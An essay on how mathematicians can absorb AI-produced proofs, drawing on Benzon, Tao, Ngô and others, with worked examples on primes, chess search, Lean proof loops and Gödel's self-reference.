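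If proofs no longer measure understanding, universities and prize committees need something else to reward. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, proposes the "motivated explanation" in *If math is more than proof* (2026). He wants new and compelling explanations to earn academic credit similar to what proofs of open problems have earned. He adds that outsiders will think proof-generating machines have made mathematicians obsolete unless the profession visibly rewards what it says it values. However, explanations are harder to judge than proofs, because experts normally agree on whether a proof is correct but can easily disagree about whether an explanation is compelling.

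### Tao on the loss of the slow route

Benzon pairs Ngô with Terence Tao, who discussed the same change in a conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen. Tao said that answers now arrive without understanding. In the past, mathematicians moved slowly towards a distant goal and found insights along the way. Kummer, for example, found his ideal numbers while working on problems he never fully solved. If a machine goes straight to the goal, people get the answer but miss what they would have found along the way.

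How much mathematicians miss by getting an answer early depends on the problem. If Ngô is right that work on the Riemann hypothesis had made no significant progress for 50 years, they lost few near-term insights there. They also keep everything they learned from the hypothesis in the 167 years it was open. The Unique Games Conjecture is a better example of Tao's worry, because people were still making progress on it when OpenAI's proof appeared.

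People can still take the slow route after they know the answer. Moshkovitz suspects that a more natural proof of the Unique Games Conjecture exists, and nothing stops her from looking for it. But the reward for doing so has shrunk. Bessis describes how this happened with what he considers his own best theorem. He thought of it on the morning of his last invited conference talk, after he had left academia to found a company, and had room for only an informal remark at the bottom of his final slide. He hoped that a bright young mathematician would write the theorem up as part of a broader theory. He later decided this had been stupid, because claiming the result had removed the incentive for anyone else to do the work.

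OpenAI's October release could have had this effect on hundreds of problems at once. Unlike Bessis, who published no proofs, OpenAI published full ones, so a reader has something to start from. But a mathematician who turns one of those papers into a clear account will still get less credit than mathematicians used to get for proving a theorem first, unless the profession adopts something like Sanderson's proposal.

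### Benzon's step, and Platonism

Benzon takes his main idea from Ngô's comparison with nature. A biologist who finds a new beetle studies what it is and how it lives, and does not complain about not having made it. Benzon regards the AI results in the same way, as "given", and thinks people now have to discover what is in them. The word "data", which Ngô also used, comes from the Latin for "things given".

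The word "nature" bothers Benzon, though, because he is not a Platonist. Mathematical Platonists believe that numbers and other mathematical objects exist independently of people, so mathematicians discover truths about them rather than invent them. *Egoless Mathematics in the AI Era* (Karthik, Sahai and Xue, 2026), a guest post on Tao's blog, gives the example that there were infinitely many prime numbers before anyone proved it.

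Euclid's proof of that fact is short. Take any finite list of primes, multiply them together and add 1. For the list 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 this gives

2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 = 30,031

Dividing 30,031 by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so its prime factors, 59 and 509, are not on the list. The same argument works for any finite list of primes, so no finite list contains them all.

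A Platonist says that this was true before Euclid and would be true even if people had never existed. Someone who thinks that people invent mathematics can answer that it follows from definitions that people chose. They decided, for instance, not to count 1 as a prime, mainly because otherwise no number would break down into primes in only one way. But even on this view, nobody can choose what follows from the definitions. By the definition of a prime, 91 is not one, because it is 7 × 13.

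Karthik and colleagues lean towards the view that mathematics is discovered, and compare a mathematician to a palaeontologist. Fossils are in the ground before anyone looks for them, but it can take extraordinary imagination to find them, or to invent the language in which a new mathematical fact makes sense. They note that people's own constructions often surprise them. A definition introduced for one purpose turns out to be useful elsewhere, or a conjecture that seemed to fit every example meets an exception.

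Benzon's argument needs only the claim that both sides accept, that people cannot choose what follows from their definitions. They can discover what follows, and a machine can discover it first. The result is then new to them, and they can study it whether or not numbers exist independently of anyone. So Benzon can call the results "given" without becoming a Platonist.

Neither view explains why a particular result is worth having. A simple program could, in principle, find every formal proof by going through all strings of symbols in order of length and keeping those that Lean accepts. Most of what it kept would be worthless, such as a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 and 3 + 3 = 6. The program would also be hopelessly slow. The Lean proof about even numbers is nearly 300 characters long, and with 100 possible characters there are 10⁶⁰⁰ strings of length 300. Karthik and colleagues argue more generally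 that a set of axioms allows endless deductions, and that being able to produce them does not show which are worth pursuing.

The mathematician Daniel Litt started from a similar thought in February 2026. He imagined a library, written by superintelligent AI systems, that holds every possible proof, so no human visitor could add a new one. He thought mathematicians would be "unbelievably excited" and get straight to work, because their job would still be to understand things. The idea's name comes from a Jorge Luis Borges story about a library of every possible book, nearly all of them gibberish.

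Litt's library contains every proof, so its visitors would first have to find the interesting ones. The AI systems of 2026 worked mostly on conjectures that people had already picked out as important. Much of the gift's value therefore comes from the mathematicians who asked the questions, which helps Benzon's case.

### How far AI output resembles nature

An AI company can decide what mathematicians see, whereas nature makes no such decision for biologists. In October OpenAI released results on fewer than a tenth of the problems it had given its model, and for nearly all of these it withheld its prompts and the model's reasoning. In the fossil comparison, this is like one company owning the quarry and displaying a selection of its finds. Visitors would see real fossils but could not tell from them what else was in the ground or how hard the fossils had been to dig out.

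The companies also have their own reasons for working on mathematical problems. On 11 September, Tao (2026) published a declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Its first 25 signatories, including Tao, were all Fields medallists. They called the goals of AI companies and of mathematicians "severely misaligned", and said that the companies' push to solve problems as a benchmark harms the science of mathematics and the people who work in it. On this account, the companies choose problems that will show off a model, which may not be the ones whose solutions would teach people most.

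In *Why are we even doing all this?* (2026), the theoretical particle physicist Rikab Gambhir makes the complaint as satire. He congratulates OpenAI on fulfilling every academic's childhood dream, in which a corporate robot burns down a rainforest to compile 700 barely readable facts that "*might* be true". He describes the October release as a marketing gimmick ahead of a public sale of shares. He has a point about the "might", since most of the results came without complete Lean proofs. A company's motives affect which theorems people receive and in what condition, but they cannot make a proved theorem false, and a mathematician who never asked for the results can still learn from them.

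A second difference from nature is that the models learned from human work. If a model combines techniques from papers that people wrote, someone who studies its proof is partly reading the human literature at second hand. Avigad thought this described every AI solution up to early October, and Ngô said much the same of most solutions before the Riemann proof. Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, disagrees. He wrote in September, in *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (Sahai 2026), that the AI systems he had worked with were already producing "beautiful new ideas" and doing much more than quickly carrying out arguments that a strong researcher would already understand.

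The evidence since then favours Sahai, at least for the hardest results. Moshkovitz, an expert on the Unique Games Conjecture, did not recognise the code at the centre of its proof, and the chain of theta lifts that Claude proposed astonished Alpöge. Both proofs also use older human ideas, as most good proofs by people do. Familiar ideas often give readers the easiest way into a difficult paper.

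In another respect, an AI proof is easier to study than a beetle, because it includes the reasons for each step. A reader can also ask the model why a particular step in its paper works, as Moshkovitz did, and check the answer. Data is probably a better comparison than nature, because scientists are used to asking who collected their data, how, and what was left out.

### Using a theorem that nobody understands

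Benzon calls the results a gift that people have yet to unwrap, which suggests that they are of little use until someone understands them. Jonathan Kujawa, a mathematician who also writes for 3 Quarks Daily, gives two examples that suggest otherwise. Biologists use AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, though nobody can fully explain how it reaches a given prediction. Many drugs also help patients though nobody knows how they work.

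Mathematics has even better examples, because a theorem that has passed a formal check is more certain than a predicted shape or a clinical trial. One of them concerns testing whether a large number n is prime. If n is prime, and a is a smaller positive whole number, then aⁿ⁻¹ always leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. So one can show that 15 is not prime without factorising it:

2¹⁴ = 16,384 = 15 × 1,092 + 4

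The remainder is 4, and a prime would have given 1. Some numbers that are not prime pass this test for some values of a, so the tester has to try several values. In 1976 Gary Miller showed that if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, a slightly stricter test needs only a fairly small number of them. Eric Bach later worked out a limit. Under that hypothesis, every odd number n that is not prime fails for some a no greater than

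2 × (ln n)²

For a number with 100 digits, this is at most about 106,000. A computer can try them all quickly, and if n passes every time, it is prime.

For 50 years this guarantee depended on an unproved hypothesis about Dirichlet L-functions. Alpöge and Claude proved that hypothesis, among other theorems, in November, so a programmer can now rely on the guarantee without having read the proof. The practical gain is small, because engineers already used a faster test with a negligible chance of error, and a slower method with a full guarantee has existed since 2002. But mathematicians have published a great many results that assume the Riemann hypothesis or a generalisation of it, and those that need only what Alpöge and Claude proved are now theorems too.

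The usual reply is that people need to understand a result to build on it. A doctor can prescribe a drug without knowing how it works, but a chemist who wants a version with fewer side effects would want to know. Similarly, anyone can use the Riemann hypothesis as a stated fact, but someone who hopes to prove a related statement needs the ideas in the proof.

This reply is right as long as people are the ones building on the results. If Alpöge and Claude go on to prove the extended Riemann hypothesis before he has mastered their first proof, they will have built on a result that no person fully understands. The case for unwrapping would then rest less on its usefulness for proving further theorems and more on the fact that people such as Ngô and Thurston value understanding for its own sake.

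### Whether AI could do the understanding too

Aaronson allows that AI might take over the work of understanding as well. For Benzon, this could mean that AI systems become good at explaining proofs to people, which would make the results more of a gift and easier to unwrap than his essay's title implies. It could also mean that the systems understand the mathematics and use it among themselves while people fall further behind.

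By late 2026 there were signs of the first, since Moshkovitz and Rubinstein had both used AI models to work through difficult proofs. Yet Tao told a Harvard audience on 16 November that AI still could not write a good textbook, according to FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics, Terence Tao says future is ‘quite bright’* (2026). The models had improved so fast at proofs that year that it would be risky to build a career on the assumption that this limitation will last.

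Sahai takes the second possibility seriously. As an undergraduate, he knew students who could follow new mathematics, but much more slowly than the best in the class, and almost all of them eventually gave up on doing research. He expects every mathematician to learn how that feels. He nevertheless calls for many more mathematicians in the title of his post, which makes sense if there will soon be more good ideas than the current number of people can take in.

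In their joint post, Karthik, Sahai and Xue then question the kind of comfort Ngô offers. Many people have responded to AI by naming abilities they think machines lack, such as creativity, intuition or taste. The three think this is a mistake, because anyone who values an ability for the advantage it gives over machines is still treating mathematics as a contest. They trace the fear of replacement to the habit, older than AI, of measuring intellectual life by publications, citations and awards. They argue that a distinguished discoverer doesn't make a truth any truer, and that anyone who understands a proof has what matters in it, whoever found it first.

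Their position would still hold if a machine asked better questions than any person, whereas Ngô's would be hard to defend. Theirs is also the more comfortable position for people with permanent jobs. A graduate student who accepts it fully still has to persuade a university to pay them to understand what a machine may already understand.

### Tao's "Math 2.0"

Tao has a fuller plan for how mathematics could benefit from AI, which he calls "Math 2.0". He had agreed more than a year earlier to give a lecture at Caltech on computer-assisted proof, originally scheduled for May. In a blog post also called *Math 2.0* (2026), he explains that events had forced him to change the lecture significantly by the time he gave it in October.

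Tao uses "Math 1.0" to mean mathematics as it was when proofs were scarce. Its institutions, traditions and rewards developed around the fact that solving an open problem was difficult and rare. AI has ended that scarcity, and Tao gives three reasons why this happened in mathematics before most other fields. Anyone can verify a proof objectively, even by machine. Finding one requires no experiments or other contact with the physical world. AI also has an enormous digital literature to train on. Tao told the Harvard audience that mathematics, which people find one of the hardest subjects, is "almost the easiest task for AI to do".

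The slides describe problem-solving as a proxy for more valuable long-term goals. It was a fairly accurate proxy while proofs were scarce, but Tao thinks that continuing to maximise it alone is now actively harmful. In Math 2.0, AI tools would instead help sustain the community of mathematicians and the role of mathematical understanding in real-world applications. He does not fear running out of problems, since there are infinitely many and no limit to how hard they can be, though this does not guarantee that people will be the ones to solve them.

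Tao's most original suggestion is close to Ngô's idea of treating AI output as data. FAS Current reports that Tao compared traditional mathematics to medicine in which doctors could study only one patient at a time. With AI, mathematicians could try one method on a thousand problems and see how often it works, as a clinical trial tests a drug on a thousand people. Nobody could do that before, he joked, because it would have taken a thousand graduate students.

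Simple statistics show what the larger number buys. If a method solves a fraction p of n problems chosen at random from some area, the margin of error for its true success rate is roughly

2 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose the method solves 30 per cent of the problems. With ten problems, the margin of error is about 29 percentage points, so the method might almost never work or might work more than half the time. With a thousand problems, the margin is about 3 points, which is small enough to compare methods or to see that a method does better in one area than another.

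Such a study needs the failures as much as the successes. If mathematicians saw only the problems a method had solved, every method would appear to work every time. The results OpenAI released in October are therefore poor material for such a study. Math 2.0 depends on companies publishing what their models could not do, or on mathematicians having strong models of their own to experiment with.

In *Will it be a golden age or a dark age for mathematics* (2026), Francesco Maggi, a mathematician at the University of Texas at Austin, describes good and bad outcomes for science as a whole. He thinks a golden age requires people to bring AI into science carefully, so that it strengthens a new generation of scientists and keeps research open, collaborative and intellectually independent. In his dark age, scientific output also rises spectacularly at first, but independent human research suffers.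 The number of theorems proved in the autumn of 2026 therefore does not indicate which age is coming.

Tao's advice to students bears on the same danger. He told them to separate the skills they want to keep from those they are willing to lose to get a job done. He leaves most of his coding and literature searches to AI and keeps the mathematics for himself. Students who let AI do all their proofs would give up the practice by which mathematicians have always learned to read difficult proofs, a skill they would need to understand the AI's results.

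## Chess, language and mathematics in Benzon's argument

Benzon has contrasted chess with language for years, and in the essay he places mathematics between the two. This comparison helps explain why Tao can call mathematics almost the easiest task for AI.

### A small board and a large world

By 2020 Benzon was arguing that AI researchers had taken their intuitions about intelligence from games like chess, and that this misled them about language. Computers could beat every human chess player but could not translate as well as a competent human translator. He set out the contrast more fully in *AI, Chess, and Language 1* (2024), a blog post in which he says he knows the rules of chess but doesn't play.

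Chess has 64 squares, six kinds of piece and exact rules for how each piece moves. White has 20 possible first moves, 16 with pawns and 4 with knights. Black has 20 replies, so there are 400 ways to play the first two moves, and 197,281 ways to play the first four. As long as some rule ends games that are going nowhere, the possible games form a finite tree, which branches wherever a player has a choice. Noughts and crosses has the same kind of tree, only far smaller. With about 30 legal moves at each turn, a chess game of 80 turns could go in roughly

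30⁸⁰ ≈ 10¹¹⁸

different ways, so no computer could go through them all.

Language has no equivalent of the chessboard. Using words well takes some knowledge of the world, and the limits of many words are vague. People can easily disagree about whether a tree stump with a cushion on it is a chair, whereas nobody argues over whether a bishop may move diagonally. Benzon adds that the number of possible texts is unlimited and that nobody could enumerate them. The second claim is wrong in the mathematical sense, since a program could list every string of letters in order of length, but there is no exact rule for picking out the strings that make sense.

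In *Computation, Chess, and Language in Artificial Intelligence* (working paper, 28 February 2026), Benzon connects the contrast with a 1975 paper on visual recognition by the mathematician Miriam Yevick. She showed that processing symbols one after another, as a conventional program does, is the most efficient way to recognise simple shapes, but that a neural network is more efficient for complicated ones. Benzon concludes that the kind of computing has to suit the world it deals with, and that AI researchers moved from symbols to neural networks without fully recognising this. Shape recognition is much narrower than intelligence in general, and in 2024 Benzon himself treated it as an open question whether Yevick's result extends that far.

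Benzon's contrast between chess and language has held up better as a description than as a forecast. In 2024 he called the writing of language models fluent but pedestrian, and saw no reason to believe they could produce every text a person could. By September 2026, according to Aaronson (2026) in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, AI systems outperformed most people at most intellectual tasks "that are well-defined enough to judge". Computers were no longer bad at language. But chess meets Aaronson's condition perfectly and much of language doesn't, so some of Benzon's distinction still holds.

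### How a chess program judges a position

Since a chess program can't follow every line of play to the end of the game, it has to stop somewhere and estimate who is winning. The simplest estimate adds up the pieces, with 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. The program then works backwards, assuming each player will choose their best move.

Suppose White is considering two moves. After the first, Black has two replies, which lead to positions worth 0 and +1 to White. After the second, Black's replies lead to −2 and +3. Black will pick the reply that is worse for White, so the first move is worth 0 and the second is worth −2. White should therefore play the first, even though the second could lead to +3. Once a chess program knows that the first move guarantees 0 and has found the −2, it can skip Black's other reply to the second move, because that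 reply can't raise the move's value above −2.

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked along these lines, as did Stockfish, the strongest program of 2016. Stockfish evaluated positions by adding up weighted features that experts had chosen by hand, such as pawn structure and king safety (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

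They had built a different kind of program at Google's DeepMind. AlphaZero started with nothing but the rules and played against itself. Its neural network takes a position s and produces two things:

(p, v) = f(s)

Here p is a list of probabilities, one for each move, and v is a number between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) describes p as a "first glance" at the board, which sets the order in which the program looks at moves. A tree search then follows the promising moves further and gives some time to moves it has hardly tried. After each practice game, training adjusts the network to bring v closer to the actual result and p closer to the moves the search preferred.

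AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, yet it was the stronger player after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, it won 28 games and drew the other 72. Stockfish later also began using a neural network to evaluate positions.

This complicates Benzon's picture. He says that symbolic computing conquered chess, which is true of Deep Blue, and he notes that the newer neural engines are black boxes. But AlphaZero and Deep Blue play by the same exact rules. Those rules determine which moves are legal and who has won, but they give very little help in judging a position in the middle of the game. That judgment is difficult even though the board is simple, and a neural network turned out to be better at it than symbolic computing. The best chess programs therefore combine the two.

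### Where mathematics fits

In his introduction to the essay, Benzon says mathematics has aspects of "both chess and computation". He apparently meant chess and natural language, since those are the two he contrasts.

Mathematics is most like chess in its formal proofs. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of formal statements. Each statement must either be an axiom or follow from two earlier ones by a single rule, which allows B to be added if A and "A implies B" are already on the list. The last statement is the theorem. Whether a list is a proof is as definite as whether a chess move is legal. Landsman and Singh, in *Is mathematics a game?*, think this formal side of mathematics resembles chess so closely that one can draw up a dictionary between them. However, they consider mathematics as a whole a "motley of language games",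 which is close to Benzon's idea of a mixture.

Unlike chess, formal mathematics is not finite. A chess player has a few dozen legal moves, whereas someone proving a theorem may bring in any number, function or intermediate statement at any point. Formal mathematics combines the exact rules of chess with the endless variety of language. This largely explains Tao's remark, because a computer can try an enormous range of ideas and find out for certain which work.

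Most proofs, however, are ordinary prose that skips steps. According to De Toffoli and Duede, the standard explanation of why such writing can establish a theorem is that someone could, in principle, turn it into a formal proof. On this view, an ordinary proof is a piece of language that gets its authority from a formal proof, which is chess-like and which usually nobody has written.

Mathematical problems also start in language, because someone has to state the question. In January 2026, AI systems solved a problem posed by Paul Erdős about when one product of factorials divides another. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls it the first recognised Erdős problem that AI solved autonomously with no earlier solution in the literature. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro wrote an informal argument, and Harmonic's Aristotle system used it to produce a proof in Lean. But the problem was vaguely worded,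 and it was unclear what Erdős had intended. Lean can check a proof of any precise version of the question but can't determine which version he meant.

A larger test suggests how much depends on definitions. *EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a public service that finds Lean proofs with a freely available language model. The researchers tried it on 450 statements about random processes, such as queues and the jittery motion of a particle in a liquid. The service proved 97 per cent of the statements whose objects were already defined in Lean's library, but only 72 per cent of those that had to assume the objects' properties instead. Ganguly and colleagues think missing definitions account for most of the gap. Some of it may be due to harder theorems, since the least-developed parts of the library tend to concern more advanced mathematics. Chess programs don't face the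 problem of missing definitions, because the board and rules are fully specified in advance.

### Proposing and checking

The simplest way to combine the two sides is a loop. A language model reads the goal and proposes a step, Lean tries the step and returns the result, and the model proposes another. Take the theorem that for every whole number n there is a prime larger than n. The model might first propose n! + 1 as the prime, where n! means 1 × 2 × 3 × … × n. Lean accepts the step and returns two new goals, to prove that n! + 1 is larger than n and to prove that it is prime. The first is easy to prove, but the second is false for some n, such as n = 4, where n! + 1 is 25, so every attempt to prove it returns an error message.

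Eventually the model backtracks and proposes p, the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, instead. p is prime by definition, so it only remains to show that p is larger than n. Euclid's argument shows this, because dividing n! + 1 by any number from 2 to n leaves a remainder of 1. When n is 4, for example, n! + 1 is 25 and p is 5. Lean accepts each step, and the proof is complete.

Lean accepted the model's choice of n! + 1 because it was legal, but it was a bad move, like leaving a queen where the opponent can take it. A system that learned only whether its steps were legal could search aimlessly for a very long time, so it also needs a way to judge its progress.

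AlphaProof takes this directly from chess. Google DeepMind (2024) describes the system as a language model coupled with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a design very close to AlphaZero's. The network reads the current goals, suggests steps, and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A tree search follows the suggestions, and Lean carries them out. When a step splits the goal into several parts, all of them need proofs, so AlphaProof evaluates the step by the part with the longest remaining proof. A chess program does much the same when it evaluates a move by the opponent's best reply.

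At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems. Together with a separate geometry program, it scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof took days on problems that contestants had to solve in hours.

AlphaProof also shows a limit of the comparison with chess, because it was modelled on a chess program but needed a great deal of human language to get started. All chess games start from the same position, so AlphaZero could generate all its own practice by playing. Proofs have no common starting position, so AlphaProof needed a vast supply of different problems, and very few existed in Lean. DeepMind therefore used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical writing, in many variants, into about 80 million formal ones. Some of the translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could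 still practise on them by trying to prove or disprove them. The network had already trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of code and mathematical text, and on 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean.

A later system, AlphaProof Nexus, relies much more on language models. According to *OEIS Open* (2026), the models write proof sketches with gaps, revise them when Lean reports errors, and can pass gaps to AlphaProof. A half-finished proof has no objective score, so the system uses other language models to rank the sketches for plausibility, clarity and novelty, then converts the rankings into Elo scores, the method used to rate chess players. Clarity and novelty are unlike the standards of chess, and no rule of logic defines them.

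This elaborate judging may matter less than one would think. Ganguly and colleagues report that in the Nexus study, a basic loop between a model and Lean solved the same nine open Erdős problems as the full system, though the loop cost more on the hardest ones. Their own service also uses a fairly plain loop. It proved 670 of 672 problems from the Putnam, a difficult competition for North American undergraduates, at an average cost of 17 cents.

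They also published records of what happens inside the loop. The model's own work took 86 per cent of the running time and Lean's checks took 9 per cent. On mathematical problems, the model did long stretches of reasoning in about a quarter of its turns at the start of a run, but in fewer than 2 per cent near the end. A quarter of all turns contained no reasoning, only requests to Lean and other tools. The model mostly planned first and tested small steps later, so "propose a step, check the step" accurately describes the second half of such a run but leaves out most of the first.

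The picture oversimplifies the famous results of 2026 even more. OpenAI has disclosed far less about its model than DeepMind did about AlphaProof, but its announcement gives the order of events in the Navier–Stokes work. The agents found the argument, and another model then put it into Lean. While working on the problem, the agents sent each other 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. They could run code, so they may have checked some steps formally along the way, but the announcement mentions Lean only at the end. Most of the search seems to have taken place in something like ordinary mathematical prose, which other agents criticized. This supports Benzon's view that mathematics is partly a matter of language more strongly than a step-by-step loop would.

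### Whether mathematics can be "solved"

The day before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster wrote, "This is a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment." He was introducing his own results with Alpöge, and was impressed by how much a mathematician and a language model could now do in a month. Scientific American quoted the remark in its report on the Navier–Stokes solution as though it were about OpenAI's machine. The comparison is odd because Kasparov was Deep Blue's opponent, whereas Buckmaster was working with the AI. But he was thinking of the consequences for how mathematicians train students, assign credit and choose what to spend their lives on, and the 1997 match is a reasonable precedent for those.

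In *On chess and mathematics*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström says that superhuman programs have left the basic nature of human chess remarkably intact. But he regrets that friendly discussion between opponents after a game has become less popular, now that everyone carries a program whose evaluations they treat as the truth. Mathematicians might take that as a warning, because talking through why something worked is the part of mathematics that Thurston most wanted to protect.

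In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede find something right in the advice that mathematicians should perhaps carry on, as chess players did. They draw on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who distinguishes the aim of a game from the point of playing it. In the party game Twister, the aim is to stay upright longest, but hardly anyone plays for the sake of winning. Likewise, a person can play a fine game of Go and lose.

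De Toffoli and Duede nevertheless call the advice an unnecessary retreat because it accepts that mathematics is a game, a description they would rather reject. They object to two assumptions behind the story that AI has solved mathematics. The first is that AI really solved the problems, which they deny for proofs that people can't understand. The second is that mathematics consists only of solving problems. Mathematicians also develop concepts and theories, ask new questions, find connections between distant areas and teach each other, and De Toffoli and Duede say none of this would end even if AI supplied perfectly readable proofs. Their second objection is much stronger, because the first gets weaker each time someone produces a clearer version of an AI proof.

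The word "solved" has a strict and a loose sense. Draughts is solved in the strict sense, since computer scientists led by Jonathan Schaeffer showed in 2007 that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Nobody has shown this for chess, though experts believe it is also a draw. People who call chess solved, as Benzon did in 2024, usually mean only that computers beat everyone. Mathematics can never be solved in the strict sense, because Church and Turing proved that no mechanical procedure can decide every statement. It could be solved in the loose sense if machines became better than every mathematician at everything mathematicians do.

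Boston Review criticises an argument that has gone around among mathematicians: AI solved Go, although people said it never could; Go is a game; mathematics is a game too; therefore AI will solve mathematics. The logic is poor, since there might be games that AI can't master, and the premise that mathematics is a game is only partly true. *The Curiously Playable Universe*, an essay whose author writes with the help of AI, makes the more useful observation that people had spent more than a century turning mathematics into something like a game before AlphaProof worked on it. Frege, Hilbert and the volunteers who wrote Lean's library all contributed to this without thinking of language models.

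People at the AI companies have made similar points. *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying, "We still haven’t solved math". His reason was that the company's Astra model was not building new branches of the subject. This is roughly what one would expect if Benzon is right about the mixture, because AI would then advance fastest where the rules are exact and a checker can verify the result.

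The other part of mathematics may not be safe either. Moshkovitz had never seen anything like the code in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, and such a new construction is at least a step towards a new concept. When a problem is too hard, AlphaProof can also make up simpler or more general versions and practise on those. Nobody gave it these questions, although it judges them only by whether they help with the original problem. Riemann did something quite different in his lecture on geometry, and it took decades for anyone to find out how useful it was.

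### Language that talks about itself

According to his introduction, Benzon ends the essay by claiming that none of this would have been possible if language could not refer to itself. His earlier work suggests what he means.

Around 1960 the linguist Roman Jakobson listed six functions of language. One of them, the metalingual function, is to talk about the language itself. People use it when they ask what "sophomore" means or tell a child that an animal is called a cow. Jakobson thought children depend on it heavily when they learn to speak.

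Hays used the idea to explain how people understand abstract words. One can point to a cow but not to charity. Hays proposed that an abstract word stands for a pattern in stories. Charity, on this account, is when someone does something nice for someone else without expecting a reward. A listener who understands this can recognise charity in stories as different as one about a loaf of bread and one about a blood donation.

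Many mathematical definitions have a similar form. The sequence 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on "converges" to 0, which means that however small a margin someone names, the terms eventually get within that margin of 0 and stay there. Convergence is the pattern of a short story, not something anyone can point to. In the story, one person names a margin and another always finds the place in the sequence after which the terms stay within it. Once mathematicians have the word, they can use it to define others, such as the derivative. Building up concepts in layers like this requires some way of saying what a new word means.

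Gödel found that even arithmetic can be used to talk about itself. His method was to code statements as numbers. Suppose the symbol "0" has the code 1 and the symbol "=" has the code 2. To code a statement, take the primes in order and raise each to the code of the corresponding symbol. The statement "0 = 0" becomes

2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90

Since 90 breaks down into primes in only one way, anyone can work back from it to the statement. Facts about statements therefore become facts about numbers. For instance, this statement begins with "0", so 90 is divisible by 2 but not by 4. A proof is a list of statements, so it can have a number too. "This statement has a proof" then becomes a complicated claim that there is a number with certain arithmetical properties.

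Gödel used this to construct a statement G that amounts to "G has no proof". It may seem impossible for a statement to contain its own code, but English has a comparable trick, due to the philosopher W. V. Quine:

"has no proof when preceded by its own quotation" has no proof when preceded by its own quotation

Putting the quoted phrase after its own quotation produces the sentence that contains it, so the sentence refers to itself without using the word "this". Now suppose a formal system could prove G. The proof would have a number, and the system could verify that number by arithmetic, so it could also prove that G has a proof. That contradicts G. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, which makes G true.

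The checking of AI proofs is affected by a related theorem of Gödel's, which says that no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. If Lean could prove, without further assumptions, that a checker for Lean proofs never accepts a false one, it would in effect have proved its own consistency. The guarantee for Breitner's con-leche therefore has to assume set theory as well.

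Three months before Benzon's essay, Aaronson had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. As a young reader he had learned from Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that the secret of intelligence would have a lot to do with self-reference and "strange loops". The physicist Roger Penrose, who denied that computers could ever think, also gave self-reference a central place. Yet by 2026 engineers had built systems that could discuss Gödel's theorem, and themselves, better than most people can. Aaronson says nobody had needed to build in anything about self-reference, except for the instructions that tell a model what it is, which he thinks it doesn't need for intelligent behaviour. The ability came as a by-product of training on text about everything. He wants the old idea to have an honourable place among discarded theories such as geocentrism and phlogiston.

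He says much the same about logic and computers. The most famous uses of self-reference in mathematics are negative, such as Gödel's theorem and Turing's proof that no program can decide whether every other program will stop. Writing down the axioms of set theory or building a computer does not require self-reference. Set theory can prove theorems about itself, and a computer can run a program on its own code, but those abilities required no extra work once the system was general enough.

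Alexis Hunt, the first reader to reply, accepted most of the conclusion but disputed the claim that the systems have no self-reference. Companies use models to supervise the training of models, which Hunt called a limited kind of "external introspection". The correction is fair but small, because early language models could already talk about language without such supervision.

Benzon and Aaronson can both be right. Benzon's claim is about language, and people were using language to talk about language long before there were engineers. Models train on text full of definitions, corrections, and arguments about what somebody meant, so nobody had to add self-reference to them. Aaronson remarks that nobody had to build it into the alphabet or the rules of grammar either, and Benzon could accept that.

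They may still differ over how much self-reference explains. If every sufficiently general system has it automatically, then "impossible without self-reference" could be true but uninformative, much as fire is impossible without light but light doesn't explain fire. Benzon needs the ability to talk about words to be part of what makes mathematics possible. His best evidence is that mathematicians could not have defined "prime" or "converges" without it, and Lean's library consists of definitions as well as proofs.

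That evidence supports a weaker claim than "self-reference" suggests, because defining a word requires people to talk about words but doesn't require any sentence to be about itself. The logician Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s how to talk about one language without self-reference by using another language. For example, a textbook in English can describe all of Lean without any Lean file referring to itself. Most mathematics needs only this kind of talk about language. The self-referential loops that fascinated Hofstadter are essential mainly to the negative theorems Aaronson lists.

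Benzon's claim is hard to test directly because every known human language can be used to talk about itself. AlphaZero offers a partial comparison, since it mastered chess without any language, whereas AlphaProof began by training on hundreds of billions of tokens of text and code. This difference fits Benzon's claim, but it would fit equally well if mathematics needed language for some other reason, such as the large stock of ideas that people have written down. A better experiment would be to train a model on text with all definitions and other remarks about words removed, and see whether it could still learn to prove theorems.

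## How mathematicians have begun to absorb the results

In the second half of his title, Benzon predicts that unwrapping the results will take time and be difficult. How long it takes depends partly on how many results there are. On 2 December, the day Benzon's essay appeared, djbinder (2026) reported in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that mathematicians and AI systems had between them resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics in the previous six months. That is more than the total for 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four.

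### Counting solved problems

djbinder ranked problems by how often papers mention them, then counted the solutions near the top of the list. An older estimate is a useful check. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) took conjectures from Wikipedia and found a half-life of about 100 years, so about half of those open at any time will have an answer a century later. On that estimate, the share that gets an answer within t years is

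1 − 2^(−t/100)

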